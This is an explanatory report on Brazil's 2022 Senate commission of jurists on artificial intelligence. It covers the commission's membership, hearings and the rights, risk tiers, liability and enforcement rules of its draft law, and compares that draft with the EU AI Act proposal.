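# Brazil's Senate Commission of Jurists on Artificial Intelligence (CJSUBIA) and its 2022 draft law

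## Why did the Senate appoint a commission of jurists, and how did it work?

In 2022 a commission of 18 legal experts, known by its Portuguese abbreviation CJSUBIA, wrote a draft law on artificial intelligence (AI) for Brazil's Federal Senate. It sat from March to December under Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a justice of the Superior Court of Justice (STJ), the highest court for most questions of federal law outside the constitution. The commission could advise senators but not legislate. Its text reached Congress as a bill in May 2023.

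Brazil's Congress has two chambers, the Chamber of Deputies and the Senate. A bill (*projeto de lei*, or PL, cited by number and year) normally has to pass both before it goes to the president of the republic, who can sign or veto it. If the second chamber amends the bill, the first decides whether to accept the amendments. In each chamber, a rapporteur writes an opinion on the bill and proposes changes. If the changes are large, or if several bills address the same subject, the rapporteur can propose a single replacement text, called a substitute bill (*substitutivo*). The president of the Senate occasionally asks a commission of jurists, made up of legal experts from outside Congress, to write the first draft of such a text, which senators are free to ignore.

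### Three bills made mostly of principles

The Senate had three AI bills waiting at the start of 2022. García and Venturini (2024), in *Participação Cidadã e Regulação da Inteligência Artificial*, trace the process back to May 2019, when Brazil signed up to the AI recommendation of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Four months later Senator Styvenson Valentim introduced PL 5051/2019, a set of principles much like the OECD's, but no committee took it up. Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo added PL 872/2021, on ethical frameworks for AI. Oliveira's *Commission of jurists responsible for creating the Artificial Intelligence regulation project* lists who introduced each of the three bills.

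The third, PL 21/2020, had got much further. Deputy Eduardo Bismarck wrote it, and the Chamber of Deputies passed it in September 2021 under an urgency procedure that lets deputies skip ordinary steps. García and Venturini describe it as the first AI bill in Latin America to reach a vote of a full chamber. The deputies had held three public hearings on the ten-article bill. Before the vote, Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of some 50 digital-rights groups and academic organisations, complained that the deputies were giving AI only a few months, when Brazil had debated the Marco Civil, its 2014 law on internet rights, for four years. The coalition also objected that the bill had no concrete tools for dealing with systems that put people at risk.

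Cueva made a legal version of this criticism in a speech on 9 June 2022, printed in Senado Federal's *Ata da 7ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). He said PL 21/2020 mentioned risk and context but banned nothing and did not define in advance which uses were high-risk. Its supporters thought that later laws, regulators or industry's own rules would keep up better with the technology. The bill spread supervision across existing agencies, an idea Cueva traced to the United States. It also made liability for harm depend mainly on fault, which he called perhaps the most criticised point and said ran against the trend elsewhere. He thought the bill's wording was generally too vague to apply to real cases.

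Bismarck had defended his approach in person at the commission's first meeting, according to the minutes in Senado Federal's *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). He and his colleagues had chosen not to try to foresee everything. They wanted to set a few parameters and leave room for Brazilian patents, university research and new wealth. Their worry was reasonable, and Cueva partly shared it. He warned at the same meeting that it was risky to answer questions nobody had yet formulated.

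Most of the jurists had risk-based regulation in mind as the alternative, in which the duties on an AI system grow with the harm it can do. Legislators ban the worst uses, require tests, records and human oversight for the dangerous ones, and leave the rest largely unregulated. In Senado Federal's *Ata da 3ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), Gustavo Xavier de Camargo, legal adviser to the industry association P&D Brasil, explained the approach with an example borrowed from another speaker. A driverless vehicle that sows seed on a farm carries a very different risk from a driverless car on a city street. A safety principle alone covers both vehicles but sets no specific requirements for either manufacturer.

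### The mandate and the members

Senate president Rodrigo Pacheco created the commission by Act 4 of 17 February 2022 to help prepare a substitute for the three bills. The commission held a preparatory meeting on 24 March and formally opened on 30 March, with 120 days to finish. Several members said at the opening that this was very little time. Under the first calendar, they were to finish by 12 August, with a break for the parliamentary recess. On 9 June Senator Eduardo Gomes, the Senate's rapporteur for the AI bills, announced a 120-day extension, which took effect on 14 July.

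The official list in Senado Federal's *Pauta da 11ª Reunião* (2022) has 18 full members and no substitutes. Several would fit in more than one row below.

| Main background | Members |
|---|---|
| Courts | Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva (chair) |
| Data protection | Laura Schertel Ferreira Mendes (rapporteur), Danilo Doneda, Bruno Bioni, Miriam Wimmer |
| Consumer law and civil liability | Claudia Lima Marques, Filipe Medon |
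| Other academic work on law and technology | Ana Frazão, Juliano Maranhão, Clara Iglesias Keller, Mariana Valente |
| Private practice | Fabrício da Mota Alves, Thiago Sombra, Georges Abboud, Wederson Siqueira, Estela Aranha |
| Senate staff | Frederico Quadros D'Almeida, Victor Marcel Pinheiro |

Cueva chaired the meetings, and colleagues credited him with getting them to agree on a text. Mendes, a law professor at the University of Brasília, was the commission's rapporteur. She combined the members' chapters and presented the result. Doneda had helped write the General Personal Data Protection Law (LGPD) of 2018, which governs what companies and public bodies may do with people's data. He was the senior figure in the field, and some of the other members had entered it through his books. He missed the final vote because of illness and died on 4 December 2022, two days before the commission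 delivered its report.

The commission's specialists in the LGPD, Brazil's general data protection law, were influential. Wimmer worked at the ANPD, which enforces the law, and on the commission's first day she asked her colleagues to preserve the gains already made under it. Mendes, Bioni and Doneda had worked on data protection for years.

### Who was missing

Complaints about the membership came within a week. On 23 February 2022 Coalizão Direitos na Rede, the coalition that had opposed PL 21/2020, published an open letter, *Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. The signatories welcomed the commission but pointed out that it had no Black or Indigenous jurists and that Pacheco had paid no attention to regional balance. They argued that this mattered because AI systems can strengthen discrimination, and the people most exposed to it would not be represented on the commission. They also objected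 to a panel made up only of lawyers. They said that AI involved more than data governance, and that questions such as how opaque an algorithm is or how to grade risks called for computer scientists, philosophers and social scientists.

The coalition asked Pacheco to appoint more members, but he did not. The 18 names Cueva read out at the opening are the same as those on the list at the end. The coalition also asked the commission to hold public hearings with a balance of race, gender and region, and to form thematic groups that included experts from other fields. The commission held hearings, which press reports at the time described as partly an answer to the criticism, according to García and Venturini. It also formed five thematic groups, but commission members coordinated all of them.

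The hearings partly made up for the commission's membership by including a wider and more diverse range of speakers, according to Ação Educativa's *A importância da Participação Social na Regulação da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), a civil-society paper. The panel on bias included Silvio Almeida of Instituto Luiz Gama and Tarcízio Silva, who studies algorithmic racism. The computer scientist Nina da Hora and Fernanda Viégas of Google spoke on the technical design of AI systems. On 29 April the chair announced two more guests, Mariah Rafaela Silva of the police-surveillance monitor O Panóptico and Joamila Brito, a data scientist from PretaLab, a network of Black women in technology. The minutes do not list either of them as a participant.

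In its final report, the commission claims that its speakers included people of many racial and gender identities. García and Venturini could not test this because the Senate published no figures on the speakers' race or gender. Venturini spoke at the panel on bias, so the study is partly an insider's account, though its counts come from public lists. The coalition had asked for a role in writing the text, which is much more than speaking for 15 minutes at a hearing.

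### From hearings to chapters

The commission held hearings on 28 and 29 April and 12 and 13 May 2022, with three panels a day. Guests spoke in person or by video, then took questions from the members. The commission had divided the subject into four blocks: what AI is and why to regulate it; its effects; rights and duties; and supervision and accountability.

The commission held four public hearings, according to the Senate's log (Senado Federal, 2022), not the 70 that some press accounts report. On 18 May, Mendes summarised them as four days with 12 panels, about 60 guests and more than 20 hours (Senado Federal, *Ata da 6ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas*, 2022). She later gave lower figures of nine themes and more than 50 experts. The nine themes match the first nine panels and omit the three held on the last day, on liability, supervision and tools for innovation. García and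 Venturini count 61 panellists.

Academics made 41% of the appearances at the hearings, the private sector 30%, civil society 21% and government 8%. The commission also took written contributions until 10 June and received 102 by Cueva's count, or 103 by García and Venturini's. The private sector sent the most, 35%, nearly all from business associations rather than single companies. Individuals sent 29%, civil society 18% and academics 12%. The Senate also streamed the hearings. When García and Venturini checked YouTube, the recording of the first day had 3,454 views and that of the fourth had 1,226.

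An international seminar followed on 9 and 10 June, with 26 speakers on seven panels. Cueva's delivery speech, Senado Federal's *Discurso Comissão de Juristas* (2022), gives the full programme, which included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the former German constitutional judge Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem, officials of the European Commission and the US Federal Trade Commission, and people from IBM and two software trade groups. Bioni had said at the opening that he hoped to learn from the global south as well as the north. Teki Akuetteh Falconer of the Africa Digital Rights' Hub and Maria Paz Canales of the Latin American group Derechos Digitales were on the programme, but most speakers worked for European or American institutions.

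By then the drafting had a structure. On 18 May the members had split into five subgroups:

1. concepts, foundations and principles
2. rights and governance rules
3. risk categories and algorithmic impact assessment (a documented study of a system's dangers to people's rights)
4. measures to encourage innovation
5. supervision and enforcement

Doneda, Wimmer, Keller, Bioni and Valente coordinated them. Each subgroup studied its subject and proposed chapters of the draft.

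### What the speakers disagreed about

Mendes reported that speakers widely agreed on the need for a law that covered the state as well as companies and set concrete duties alongside principles. The demand for concrete duties was already an argument against PL 21/2020. On other questions, speakers disagreed with each other or with the commission.

Liability was the sharpest of these disputes. Civil-law specialists at the hearing of 13 May attacked the fault rule in PL 21/2020 and debated whether AI needed its own liability regime or whether existing law would do. Camargo, for P&D Brasil, wanted liability to follow risk. He cited a 2020 resolution of the European Parliament which, as he described it, kept fault-based liability for low-risk systems. Dora Kaufman, a professor in São Paulo, had cited the same resolution but included a detail that Camargo left out, that the law would presume fault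 for lower-risk systems and the company would have to disprove it. Medon had argued on the first day against any single rule for all AI. The commission adopted the risk tiers that industry wanted, but in the version Kaufman described, with strict liability (liability without fault) for the riskier systems and presumed fault for the others, which put the burden of proof on companies in the lower tier.

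The Chamber's bill left supervision to existing agencies, each in its own sector. Camargo, speaking for industry, wanted the law itself to settle the model. He was open to a central body that would set basic rules and coordinate the sectoral regulators, since no single agency could know every use of AI. Within the commission, Keller warned against encouraging self-regulation where fundamental rights were at stake, while Wimmer wanted room for codes of conduct and rules written jointly by industry and the state. The members chose a central authority. Mendes favored one because somebody had to receive the impact assessments, update the list of high-risk uses and check that companies complied. But the members let the executive decide which body this would be, so they only partly met Camargo's request. They also allowed for codes of good practice, which the authority could approve.

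The commission departed furthest from what it had heard when it dealt with facial recognition. Valente raised a ban on police use at the opening meeting, citing the danger of discrimination and stigma. At the end of the panel on risk, by Mendes's account, the speakers agreed that some uses "need to or could" be banned. She gave the examples of machines that decide over life and death and facial recognition for public security. She also noted a legal gap, since the LGPD applies to policing only in general terms. The commission banned neither of these uses. It made real-time biometric identification by the police conditional on a separate federal law. This is a real limit, but a later Congress can lift it by passing that law. Ação Educativa lists the missing ban among civil society's complaints about the draft.

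### The vote

On 1 December 2022, the members voted on the report in a meeting that lasted 49 minutes. Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), the shorthand transcript, records that Mendes presented the report by video from Germany and that Cueva then asked for comments. When nobody had any, he asked those in favour to stay as they were and declared the report approved without a roll call. Mendes said afterwards that the members had agreed on the text unanimously, which they had hardly imagined they could do.

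The public record shows little of how the members agreed on a text. The Senate's log lists only one meeting between the June seminar and the vote. It took place on 20 October, and the entry mentions only the approval of old minutes. At the delivery meeting on 6 December, Cueva said that members had voiced their opinions intensely in the internal meetings and very little in the public ones (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2022). Sombra added that they were very different people and that the text was the product of a lot of compromise. Anyone can read the hearings, but the public transcripts do not show who gave way on liability or facial recognition, or what they got in return.

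Maranhão explained after the vote that the members had dealt only with the relations between those who supply AI, those who use it and those it affects. They had left jobs, the environment and public investment in AI to other laws and policies, he said.

The commission handed its report to Pacheco on 6 December and kept the text private until then because small formal corrections were still under way. The report was more than 900 pages long and included a draft law of a little over 40 articles.

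## What did the 2022 draft require?

The draft and its explanatory memorandum take up about 50 pages of Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022). Most of the rest consists of summaries of the hearings and written contributions, and a survey of AI regulators in OECD countries. Five months later, Pacheco (2023) introduced nearly the same text in the Senate as *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023*. The first 34 articles of the two texts differ only in minor wording, and a later Senate committee on AI judged in a Senado Federal report that the bill had used the jurists' draft to a large extent.

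Mendes described the draft as having three pillars: rights for people affected by AI systems, classification of those systems by risk, and governance duties for the organisations that supply or use them. The draft then sets out rules on liability, supervision and innovation.

### Systems, suppliers and operators

Article 4 defines an AI system as a computer system, with some degree of autonomy, designed to infer how to reach a given set of objectives. The system uses machine learning, logic and knowledge representation, or both, to turn data from people or machines into predictions, recommendations or decisions that can influence a real or virtual environment. This wide definition covers older software that draws conclusions from rules written by experts, as well as systems that learn from data. Its limits are less clear, since a bank that scores borrowers with a fixed table of points could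 argue that the table infers nothing.

The draft's duties fall on suppliers and operators, which it collectively calls "AI agents". A supplier (*fornecedor*) develops an AI system, or has one developed, to market it or use it in a service under its own name, whether or not it charges. An operator (*operador*) uses a system in its own name or for its own benefit. Either can be a person, a company or a public body, and an organisation that builds a system for its own service is both.

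Some foreign texts call the operator a "user". Mendes said at the 1 December meeting, according to the Senado Federal's transcript, that the commission avoided that word because Brazilians take it to mean the end consumer. The definition of an operator excludes personal, non-professional use. The draft has no general exemption for defence or research.

### Rights at every level of risk

Article 5 lists six rights, and later articles set out what most of them involve:

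- **Prior information (Article 7).** Before signing a contract or using a system, people can find out that it is automated, what it does, who operates it, what part humans play and what kinds of personal data it uses.
- **Explanation (Article 8).** On request, and free of charge, they can learn the main factors behind a particular decision, in language they can understand. The deadline is 15 days, with one extension of 15 days for complex cases.
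- **Contestation (Article 9).** They can challenge a result and have wrong or outdated data corrected.
- **Human participation (Articles 10 and 11).** They can ask for a person to intervene or review the result. Where a decision is hard to reverse or could endanger life, a human must make the final determination whether or not anyone asks.
- **Non-discrimination (Article 12).** They have a right to fair and equal treatment and to the correction of discriminatory bias.
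- **Privacy and data protection.** Here the draft mostly refers to existing law, above all the LGPD.

Mendes stressed that these rights do not depend on a system's risk grade. However, people can contest a result or ask for human review only if the result has relevant legal effects or significantly affects their interests. Someone who dislikes a song recommendation could ask for an explanation but probably not for a human reviewer. An operator can avoid human review by proving that it is impossible, but must then find another effective way to re-examine the decision and repair any harm.

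The right to non-discrimination is the broadest. Article 4 covers indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral rule puts a particular group at a disadvantage without a reasonable and legitimate justification. The memorandum takes its definitions from the Inter-American Convention against Racism, which has the rank of a constitutional amendment in Brazil. Article 12 forbids anyone to deploy a system that *may* lead to discrimination. Read literally, that could cover almost any system that sorts people. The ban's reach therefore depends heavily on the exception for differences with a demonstrated, reasonable and legitimate purpose, and courts would have to decide how far that exception goes.

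### Grading the risk

The draft required suppliers to do a preliminary assessment of every system's risk before putting it on the market or into service (Article 13). Mendes thought this would be simple, since the supplier only had to check its system against a list. If the result was not high risk, the supplier had to keep a record but did not have to send it to the authority. The authority could later reclassify the system and penalise a false or incomplete assessment. This kept paperwork down but left the authority to find mistakes in suppliers' assessments of their own products.

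Article 14 bans three uses as excessive risk:

1. subliminal techniques that lead people to behave in ways that harm their health or safety, or that go against the law's foundations
2. systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of a group, such as children or people with disabilities, to the same end
3. universal scoring by public authorities, based on people's social behaviour or personality, to decide their access to goods, services or public policies, where this is illegitimate or disproportionate

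Mendes admitted that the first two bans added little, because the consumer code already prohibited similar practices. The ban on social scoring covers only the state, and even then a government could defend its scores as legitimate and proportionate.

Under Article 15, the police could use real-time biometric identification, such as facial recognition on street cameras, only if a separate federal law allowed it and a judge authorised it for an individual criminal case. They would also have to be prosecuting a crime with a maximum sentence above two years, looking for victims or missing people, or dealing with a crime in progress. An official would have to check each match before anyone acted on it. The article covers only continuous, remote identification in places open to the public, so a police search through stored photographs would generally fall under the high-risk rules instead.

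Article 17 lists 14 high-risk uses:

1. safety devices in critical infrastructure, such as traffic control, water and electricity
2. education and training, including admissions and the monitoring of students
3. hiring, promotion, dismissal, and the allocation and evaluation of work
4. access to essential public and private services, including welfare
5. assessment of people's capacity to take on debt, and credit ratings
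6. dispatch of emergency services
7. the administration of justice
8. autonomous vehicles that could injure people
9. health care, including help with diagnosis
10. biometric identification
11. criminal investigation and public security, including predictions of who will offend
12. police searches for hidden patterns in large sets of data
13. assessment of evidence, and prediction of offences from profiles, by administrative authorities
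14. migration and border control

The list is closed, which Mendes defended as giving companies legal certainty. It omits social media feeds and targeted advertising, although the memorandum names both among the ways AI already affects people every day. Only the general duties would apply to them unless the authority added them to the list.

Article 18 allows the authority to add new cases to the high-risk and banned lists. Each addition must meet at least one of nine criteria, including large scale, harm that is hard to reverse, effects on a vulnerable group and low transparency. The authority must first consult any regulator for the sector, hold a public consultation and hearing, and analyse the regulatory impact. This power partly addresses the concern that a fixed list would become outdated, but it also means that an agency could ban a use of AI without a vote in Congress.

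### Duties of governance

Article 19 requires suppliers and operators of every AI system to be open about their use of AI, manage data to limit bias, follow data protection law, keep training and test data properly organised, and build in security. These duties last from the system's first design until its retirement.

For high-risk systems, Article 20 adds requirements for technical documentation, automatic logs, tests of accuracy and robustness, closer control of bias in the data, and measures to make results explainable. It also calls for an inclusive development team. The people who oversee the system must understand its limits, know that humans tend to trust automated results too much, and have the power to override a result or stop the system.

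The main safeguard for high-risk systems is the algorithmic impact assessment (Articles 22 to 26). A functionally independent person or team with technical, scientific and legal knowledge carries it out in four steps: preparation, risk identification, mitigation and monitoring. The assessors record the foreseeable harms, how likely and serious they are, how many people they could affect, the system's benefits, the test results and the remaining risk. If the effects could be irreversible, they must consider even incomplete or speculative evidence.

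The assessors can work for the supplier unless the authority requires outside assessors. The authority receives the assessment, and its conclusions, excluding trade secrets, go into a public database of high-risk systems. Suppliers and operators must update the assessment throughout the system's life and consult interested parties each time. If they discover an unexpected risk to people's rights after launch, they must immediately tell the authority and the people affected. The draft assigns the assessment to "AI agents," its term for suppliers and operators, but doesn't divide the work between them, which would matter whenever one company buys a system from another.

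The members debated a whole chapter on the state's use of AI, Mendes said, but settled on one article of extra duties. Under Article 21, public bodies must hold a consultation and a hearing before they use a high-risk system, log who uses it and why, and guarantee citizens an explanation and review by a human official. They must also publish their preliminary assessments whatever the risk grade, a requirement that does not apply to companies. If they cannot eliminate or substantially reduce the risks that an impact assessment finds, they must stop using the system. Companies have no such automatic duty, though the authority can suspend their systems as a penalty.

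### Liability, supervision and fines

Article 27 requires a supplier or operator that causes harm to repair it in full, however autonomous the system was. For high-risk and excessive-risk systems, liability is strict, and each company is liable for its own share of the damage. For all other systems, the article presumes fault.

Under Article 28, a company is not liable if it proves that it did not put the system into circulation, use it or profit from it, that the victim or a third party was solely to blame, or that the harm came from a *caso fortuito externo*, an unforeseeable event outside the ordinary risks of the business. AGORA's *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023) translates this term as "fortuitous event or force majeure", which omits "external" and makes the defence look wider than it is. Article 29 leaves the consumer code in force, with its own rules of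 strict and joint liability.

Suppliers and operators must report serious incidents to the authority, including risks to life, breakdowns of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, and serious violations of fundamental rights (Article 31). They must report within a "reasonable" period, which the draft leaves the authority to define. After receiving a report, the authority can order the company to reverse or limit the damage.

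The executive would pick the authority from within the federal administration (Article 32). The authority would issue the detailed rules, investigate, impose penalties and coordinate with sector regulators. It could also set lighter procedures for small companies and startups. The draft sets no conditions for the authority's budget or its independence from the government, which is a serious gap because the law leaves so much for the authority to decide.

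Article 36 of Pacheco's bill caps a fine at R$50 million per infraction, about US$10 million at the time. For a private company, the fine also cannot exceed 2% of its group's revenue in Brazil in the previous year, excluding taxes. The R$50 million cap is the lower limit for groups with revenue above R$2.5 billion. A group with revenue of R$100 billion could be fined at most 0.05% of a year's revenue for one infraction. Suspension of a system, or a ban on using certain databases, could hurt such a company far more. For a prohibited use, the authority must impose at least a fine and, on a company, a partial or total suspension of its activities.

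### Sandboxes, data mining and general-purpose systems

The draft's innovation measures were fairly modest. The authority could approve regulatory sandboxes, supervised settings in which companies test new products. Applicants would have to describe the innovation, the improvement they expected and how they would wind the project down. Participants would still be liable for harm to others (Articles 38 to 41).

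Article 42 creates a copyright exception for text and data mining, the automated extraction of patterns from large collections of material. Research and news organisations, museums, archives and libraries could copy works for this purpose, provided they did not simply reproduce or display the originals, took no more than they needed, did not unjustifiably harm the owners' economic interests and did not compete with the works' normal exploitation. They would have to keep any copies secure and only for as long as necessary.

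Others, including commercial developers, could use the same exception for "analytical activities" if they had lawful access to the works and did not communicate them to the public. The memorandum adds that the mining must not serve "expressive" ends, but Article 42 does not use that wording. It is unclear whether a company could train an image generator on artists' work under this rule.

The draft addresses general-purpose systems, which have many possible uses, in one sentence. Under Article 13, their suppliers must include the intended purposes or applications in the preliminary assessment, with reference to the high-risk list. The draft does not define these systems or set separate duties for the companies that build them. Because risk depends on use, a general text model that is not high-risk when it helps a novelist would become high-risk if a bank used it to rate borrowers. If the supplier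 had not foreseen that use, its assessment would not cover the risk. The authority could reclassify the system, but only after learning how the bank was using it.

### A refused loan, step by step

At the delivery meeting, Bioni gave credit decisions as an example of what the draft protects people against, according to the Senado Federal's transcript. Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring system from a software company and uses it to refuse a woman a loan.

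Suppose a software company sells a bank a system that rates applicants' credit. The company is the supplier and the bank is the operator. Before the sale, the supplier checks Article 17, finds credit ratings at item V and classifies the system as high-risk. The two companies must then arrange an impact assessment, send it to the authority and test the system for bias. If the tests show that the system gives lower ratings to applicants from certain postcodes, most of whom are Black, this could be indirect discrimination, even though postcode looks like a neutral criterion. The companies would have to show a reasonable and legitimate justification or change the system.

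When the woman applies, the bank has to tell her beforehand that software will assess her, what data it uses and what part its staff play. If she asks why she was refused, the bank has 15 days, or 30 if the case is complex, to give her the main factors, the source of the data, how much the score contributed to the decision and, where appropriate, how the criteria were weighted in her case. The bank might object that the weights are a trade secret. The draft doesn't settle whether that would limit her right to an explanation, because Article 20 protects trade secrets when results are explained, but Article 8, which creates the right, does not mention them.

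Suppose a woman is refused a loan and learns that the scoring system counted a debt she paid off years ago. Under the 2022 draft, she can have the record corrected, contest the refusal and ask for a person to review it. Article 9 also lets her object that the system did not adequately consider her as an individual, though this objection fits awkwardly with credit scoring, which compares applicants with other people who have similar records. The draft entitles her to a fair review by someone free to overturn the score, but it does not guarantee her the loan.

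If the bank does not resolve her complaint in time, she can petition the authority (Article 32) or go to court, alone or as part of a collective action. Because the system is high-risk, she would not have to prove that the bank was careless, but she would still have to show that the system harmed her. If the court treats her as a consumer, the consumer code also applies, and she could claim the full amount from either company. The companies would also have to report any serious incident. One mistaken refusal would probably not qualify, but it could well be a serious incident if the system had been turning down Black applicants across the country.

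### What the members left out

The draft partly covers jobs, the environment and investment, which Maranhão lists as omissions. It classifies the use of AI in hiring, dismissal and staff monitoring as high-risk, but has no measures for people whose jobs disappear because of AI. Article 2 includes environmental protection among the law's foundations, and companies must report serious environmental damage, but they do not have to measure the energy or water their systems consume. The authority must promote Brazil's national AI strategy, but the draft provides no new public money or tax incentives to support it.

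*Proposta para aperfeiçoamento do Substitutivo ao PL 21/20* (Maranhão, Vainzof and colleagues, 2023) addressed investment in a draft chapter on promoting innovation in AI. The chapter built on Brazil's 2004 innovation law and its 2014 law on partnerships between the state and civil society organisations.

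## How much of the draft came from the EU AI Act?

The jurists could not have copied the EU AI Act, because it did not exist yet. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published its proposal in April 2021. During 2022 the Council, where the member governments sit, circulated revised versions and settled its position on 6 December, the day the jurists delivered their report. The European Parliament voted on its own amendments in June 2023. The text was still awaiting Parliament's final vote when the Portuguese law firm Morais Leitão wrote its guide, *Regulamento Inteligência Artificial* (2024). Regulation 2024/1689 came into force in August 2024. The fair comparison for the jurists' draft is therefore with the 2021 proposal and the Council's interim texts.

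Irina Orssich, head of AI policy at the European Commission, explained the proposed EU AI Act to the jurists at their June 2022 seminar, according to the Senado Federal transcript. She described a pyramid with four kinds of banned practice at the top. High-risk systems came below them, and companies could sell these if they met requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Chatbots and a few other systems would only have to make clear to people what they were dealing with. All other systems would face no new duties, though the Commission would encourage voluntary codes.

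| | EU proposal, April 2021 | Brazil's 2022 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Software built with listed techniques, including statistical methods (Art. 3, Annex I) | A system that infers how to reach objectives, using machine learning, logic or both (Art. 4) |
| Who is regulated | Providers and users, plus importers and distributors (Arts. 2, 3, 16–29) | Suppliers and operators (Art. 4) |
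| Bans | Harmful subliminal techniques, exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities, most live biometric identification by police (Art. 5) | Harmful subliminal techniques, exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities (Art. 14) |
| Live biometric identification by police | Three exceptions to the ban, under national law and with prior authorisation except in emergencies (Art. 5) | Only under a separate federal law and with a judge's authorisation (Art. 15) |
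| High-risk list | Eight areas, plus AI in products that EU safety law already covers (Art. 6, Annexes II and III) | 14 uses, including autonomous vehicles and health care (Art. 17) |
| Individual rights | Notice of chatbots, deepfakes, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation (Art. 52) | Six rights, including explanation, contestation and human review (Arts. 5–12) |
| Impact assessment | No assessment of effects on rights as such; risk management and a conformity check before sale (Arts. 9, 43) | Algorithmic impact assessment, with public conclusions (Arts. 22–26) |
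| Civil liability | No rules | Strict for high and excessive risk, presumed fault for the rest (Arts. 27–29) |
| Enforcement | National authorities and a European board; fines up to €30 million or 6% of world turnover, whichever is higher (Arts. 56–59, 71) | A central federal authority; fines up to R$50 million and 2% of revenue in Brazil (Arts. 32–36) |

### Where the wording matches

Somebody on the commission plainly worked from the EU proposal. The borrowing is clearest in the police uses on the high-risk list. Brazilian statutes use *pessoa natural* for an individual, as does most of the draft in Senado Federal's final report. But two items in Article 17 and one criterion in Article 18 use *pessoa singular*, the term in Portugal and in the Portuguese version of EU laws. The item on searching large sets of data for hidden patterns follows the EU's Portuguese text almost word for word.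 So does Article 41, on liability in sandboxes, which also uses a European phrase for "sandbox" (*ambiente de testagem*) that the jurists used nowhere else.

The definition of a supplier also closely follows the EU's definition of a provider. Article 20 lists five things that the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to do, the same five as in Article 14 of the EU proposal. Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar in Brussels, had explained Article 14 to the jurists at the seminar.

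The definition of AI has a more mixed origin. The jurists did not use the EU's original version, which relied on an annex of techniques. Their wording is much closer to the Council's drafts from the second half of 2022, which also describe a system that infers how to reach objectives through machine learning, logic or both. The references to real or virtual environments and differing degrees of autonomy come from the OECD's 2019 definition, which Hildebrandt had also presented. According to the Senado Federal transcript, Mendes told her colleagues on 1 December that they had drawn on several proposals and many international documents.

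Matching words can show that the drafters used a text, but not why they chose it or what they rejected. The final report lists 13 internal meetings between June and December 2022 but does not record what anyone said at them. Similarity is also weak evidence of borrowing where both texts had a common source. Orssich told the jurists that the OECD had strongly inspired the EU's definition.

The jurists adopted many of the EU proposal's requirements but none of its procedures for testing and marking products. The proposal was built on product-safety law, so a provider would test a high-risk system against technical standards, in some cases with an outside body, and put a CE mark on it before selling it anywhere in the single market. The jurists also put autonomous vehicles and medical uses directly on their high-risk list, whereas the EU dealt with cars and medical devices mainly through its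 existing product laws.

The draft also gave the Brazilian authority more power than the EU proposal gave the European Commission. The authority could extend both the high-risk list and the bans. The Commission could add high-risk uses only within the eight listed areas, and a new ban required new legislation.

### Rights, liability and the word "operator"

The draft differs most from the EU proposal in the rights it gives people affected by AI. The EU proposal placed duties on companies and had regulators enforce them, but it gave someone who lost a job or a loan because of an AI system no right to an explanation. The jurists wrote in their memorandum that they wanted to combine risk-based and rights-based regulation, and most of the rights in their draft apply however low the risk.

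The LGPD was the obvious model. It already lets people request a review of decisions made solely by automated means, and Article 9 of the draft cites it on the correction of data. The researcher Paulo Rená pointed out at the hearings that the LGPD does not guarantee that a human will do the review. Article 10 of the draft adds that guarantee. Bruno Miragem, of the consumer-law institute Brasilcon, had warned that human review of every decision would be impracticable and suggested limiting it by risk, but the jurists limited it by the decision's effect on the person.

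The LGPD itself borrows a good deal from the EU's 2016 data protection regulation, so some of what looks Brazilian in the draft came indirectly from Europe. At the hearings, the jurists also heard about Chinese rules from Luca Belli, a law professor in Rio de Janeiro. Those rules impose a general duty to explain algorithmic recommendations, whatever the level of risk. The jurists did not name China as a source, but on this point their draft is closer to the Chinese approach than to the EU proposal.

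The fines come from the LGPD, which has the same rate and cap. They are far lower than the EU's for a large multinational. Mendes also compared the draft's codes of good practice to those under the LGPD.

The liability rules draw on the Consumer Defence Code and resemble the two tiers in the European Parliament's 2020 resolution, a request for legislation unrelated to the text of the AI Act. For the impact assessment, the draft also cites the code's rules on dangerous products to explain what the public should learn about remaining risks.

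The jurists rejected the EU's term "user" as too close to "consumer", but their replacement, "operator", already has a different meaning in the LGPD, Brazil's data protection law. There, an *operador* is a firm that processes data on another's behalf, and the one that makes the decisions about that processing is the *controlador*. A bank that runs a credit-scoring system for its own purposes would be the operator under the AI draft and the controller under the LGPD, so companies would have to keep the two meanings apart when complying with both laws.

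Other influences are easier to trace. The first principle in Article 3 (inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being) is also the OECD's first principle. Palhares and Villela (2023) noted in *Proposta de regulação da Inteligência Artificial é apresentada ao Senado Federal* that the jurists had relied on OECD recommendations, as the deputies had in PL 21/2020. According to the memorandum, impact assessments are prominent in the draft because of American and European experience. The Senate's survey of AI regulators, more than 600 pages long, covered 31 OECD countries.

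### What Europeans told the commission

Orssich described the EU proposal without urging Brazil to adopt it. She admitted its definition of AI was very controversial in the negotiations, which she hoped would finish in 2023. The European academics on the same programme were more critical, and several of their complaints concern points on which the Brazilian draft differs from the EU's.

Hildebrandt argued that high-level principles would not protect anyone and that protection depended on the details of binding law. She wanted anyone who puts an AI system on the market or uses one to first assess its effects on fundamental rights. The Brazilian draft requires this assessment, which the EU proposal did not.

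Indra Spiecker, a law professor in Frankfurt, called the proposal a very important step but thought it regulated too little below the high-risk tier. She asked for strict liability, stronger rights for third parties and a fairer burden of proof, since people can hardly prove manipulation by a system they may not know about. She also wanted the law to cover economic damage as well as physical and psychological harm. The draft's ban on manipulation partly does this, because it covers behaviour that goes against the law's foundations, which include consumer protection.

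Hans Micklitz, of the European University Institute in Florence, complained that the EU had left consumers out of its draft AI Act. He said that Brazil's consumer law had a constitutional basis and a wider social purpose than Europe's, which treats consumers mainly as participants in a market. He also warned the jurists that the draft they were using as a model was unsettled, with about 4,000 amendments under discussion. The European Commission had yet to propose anything on liability, and he hoped Brazil would move first.

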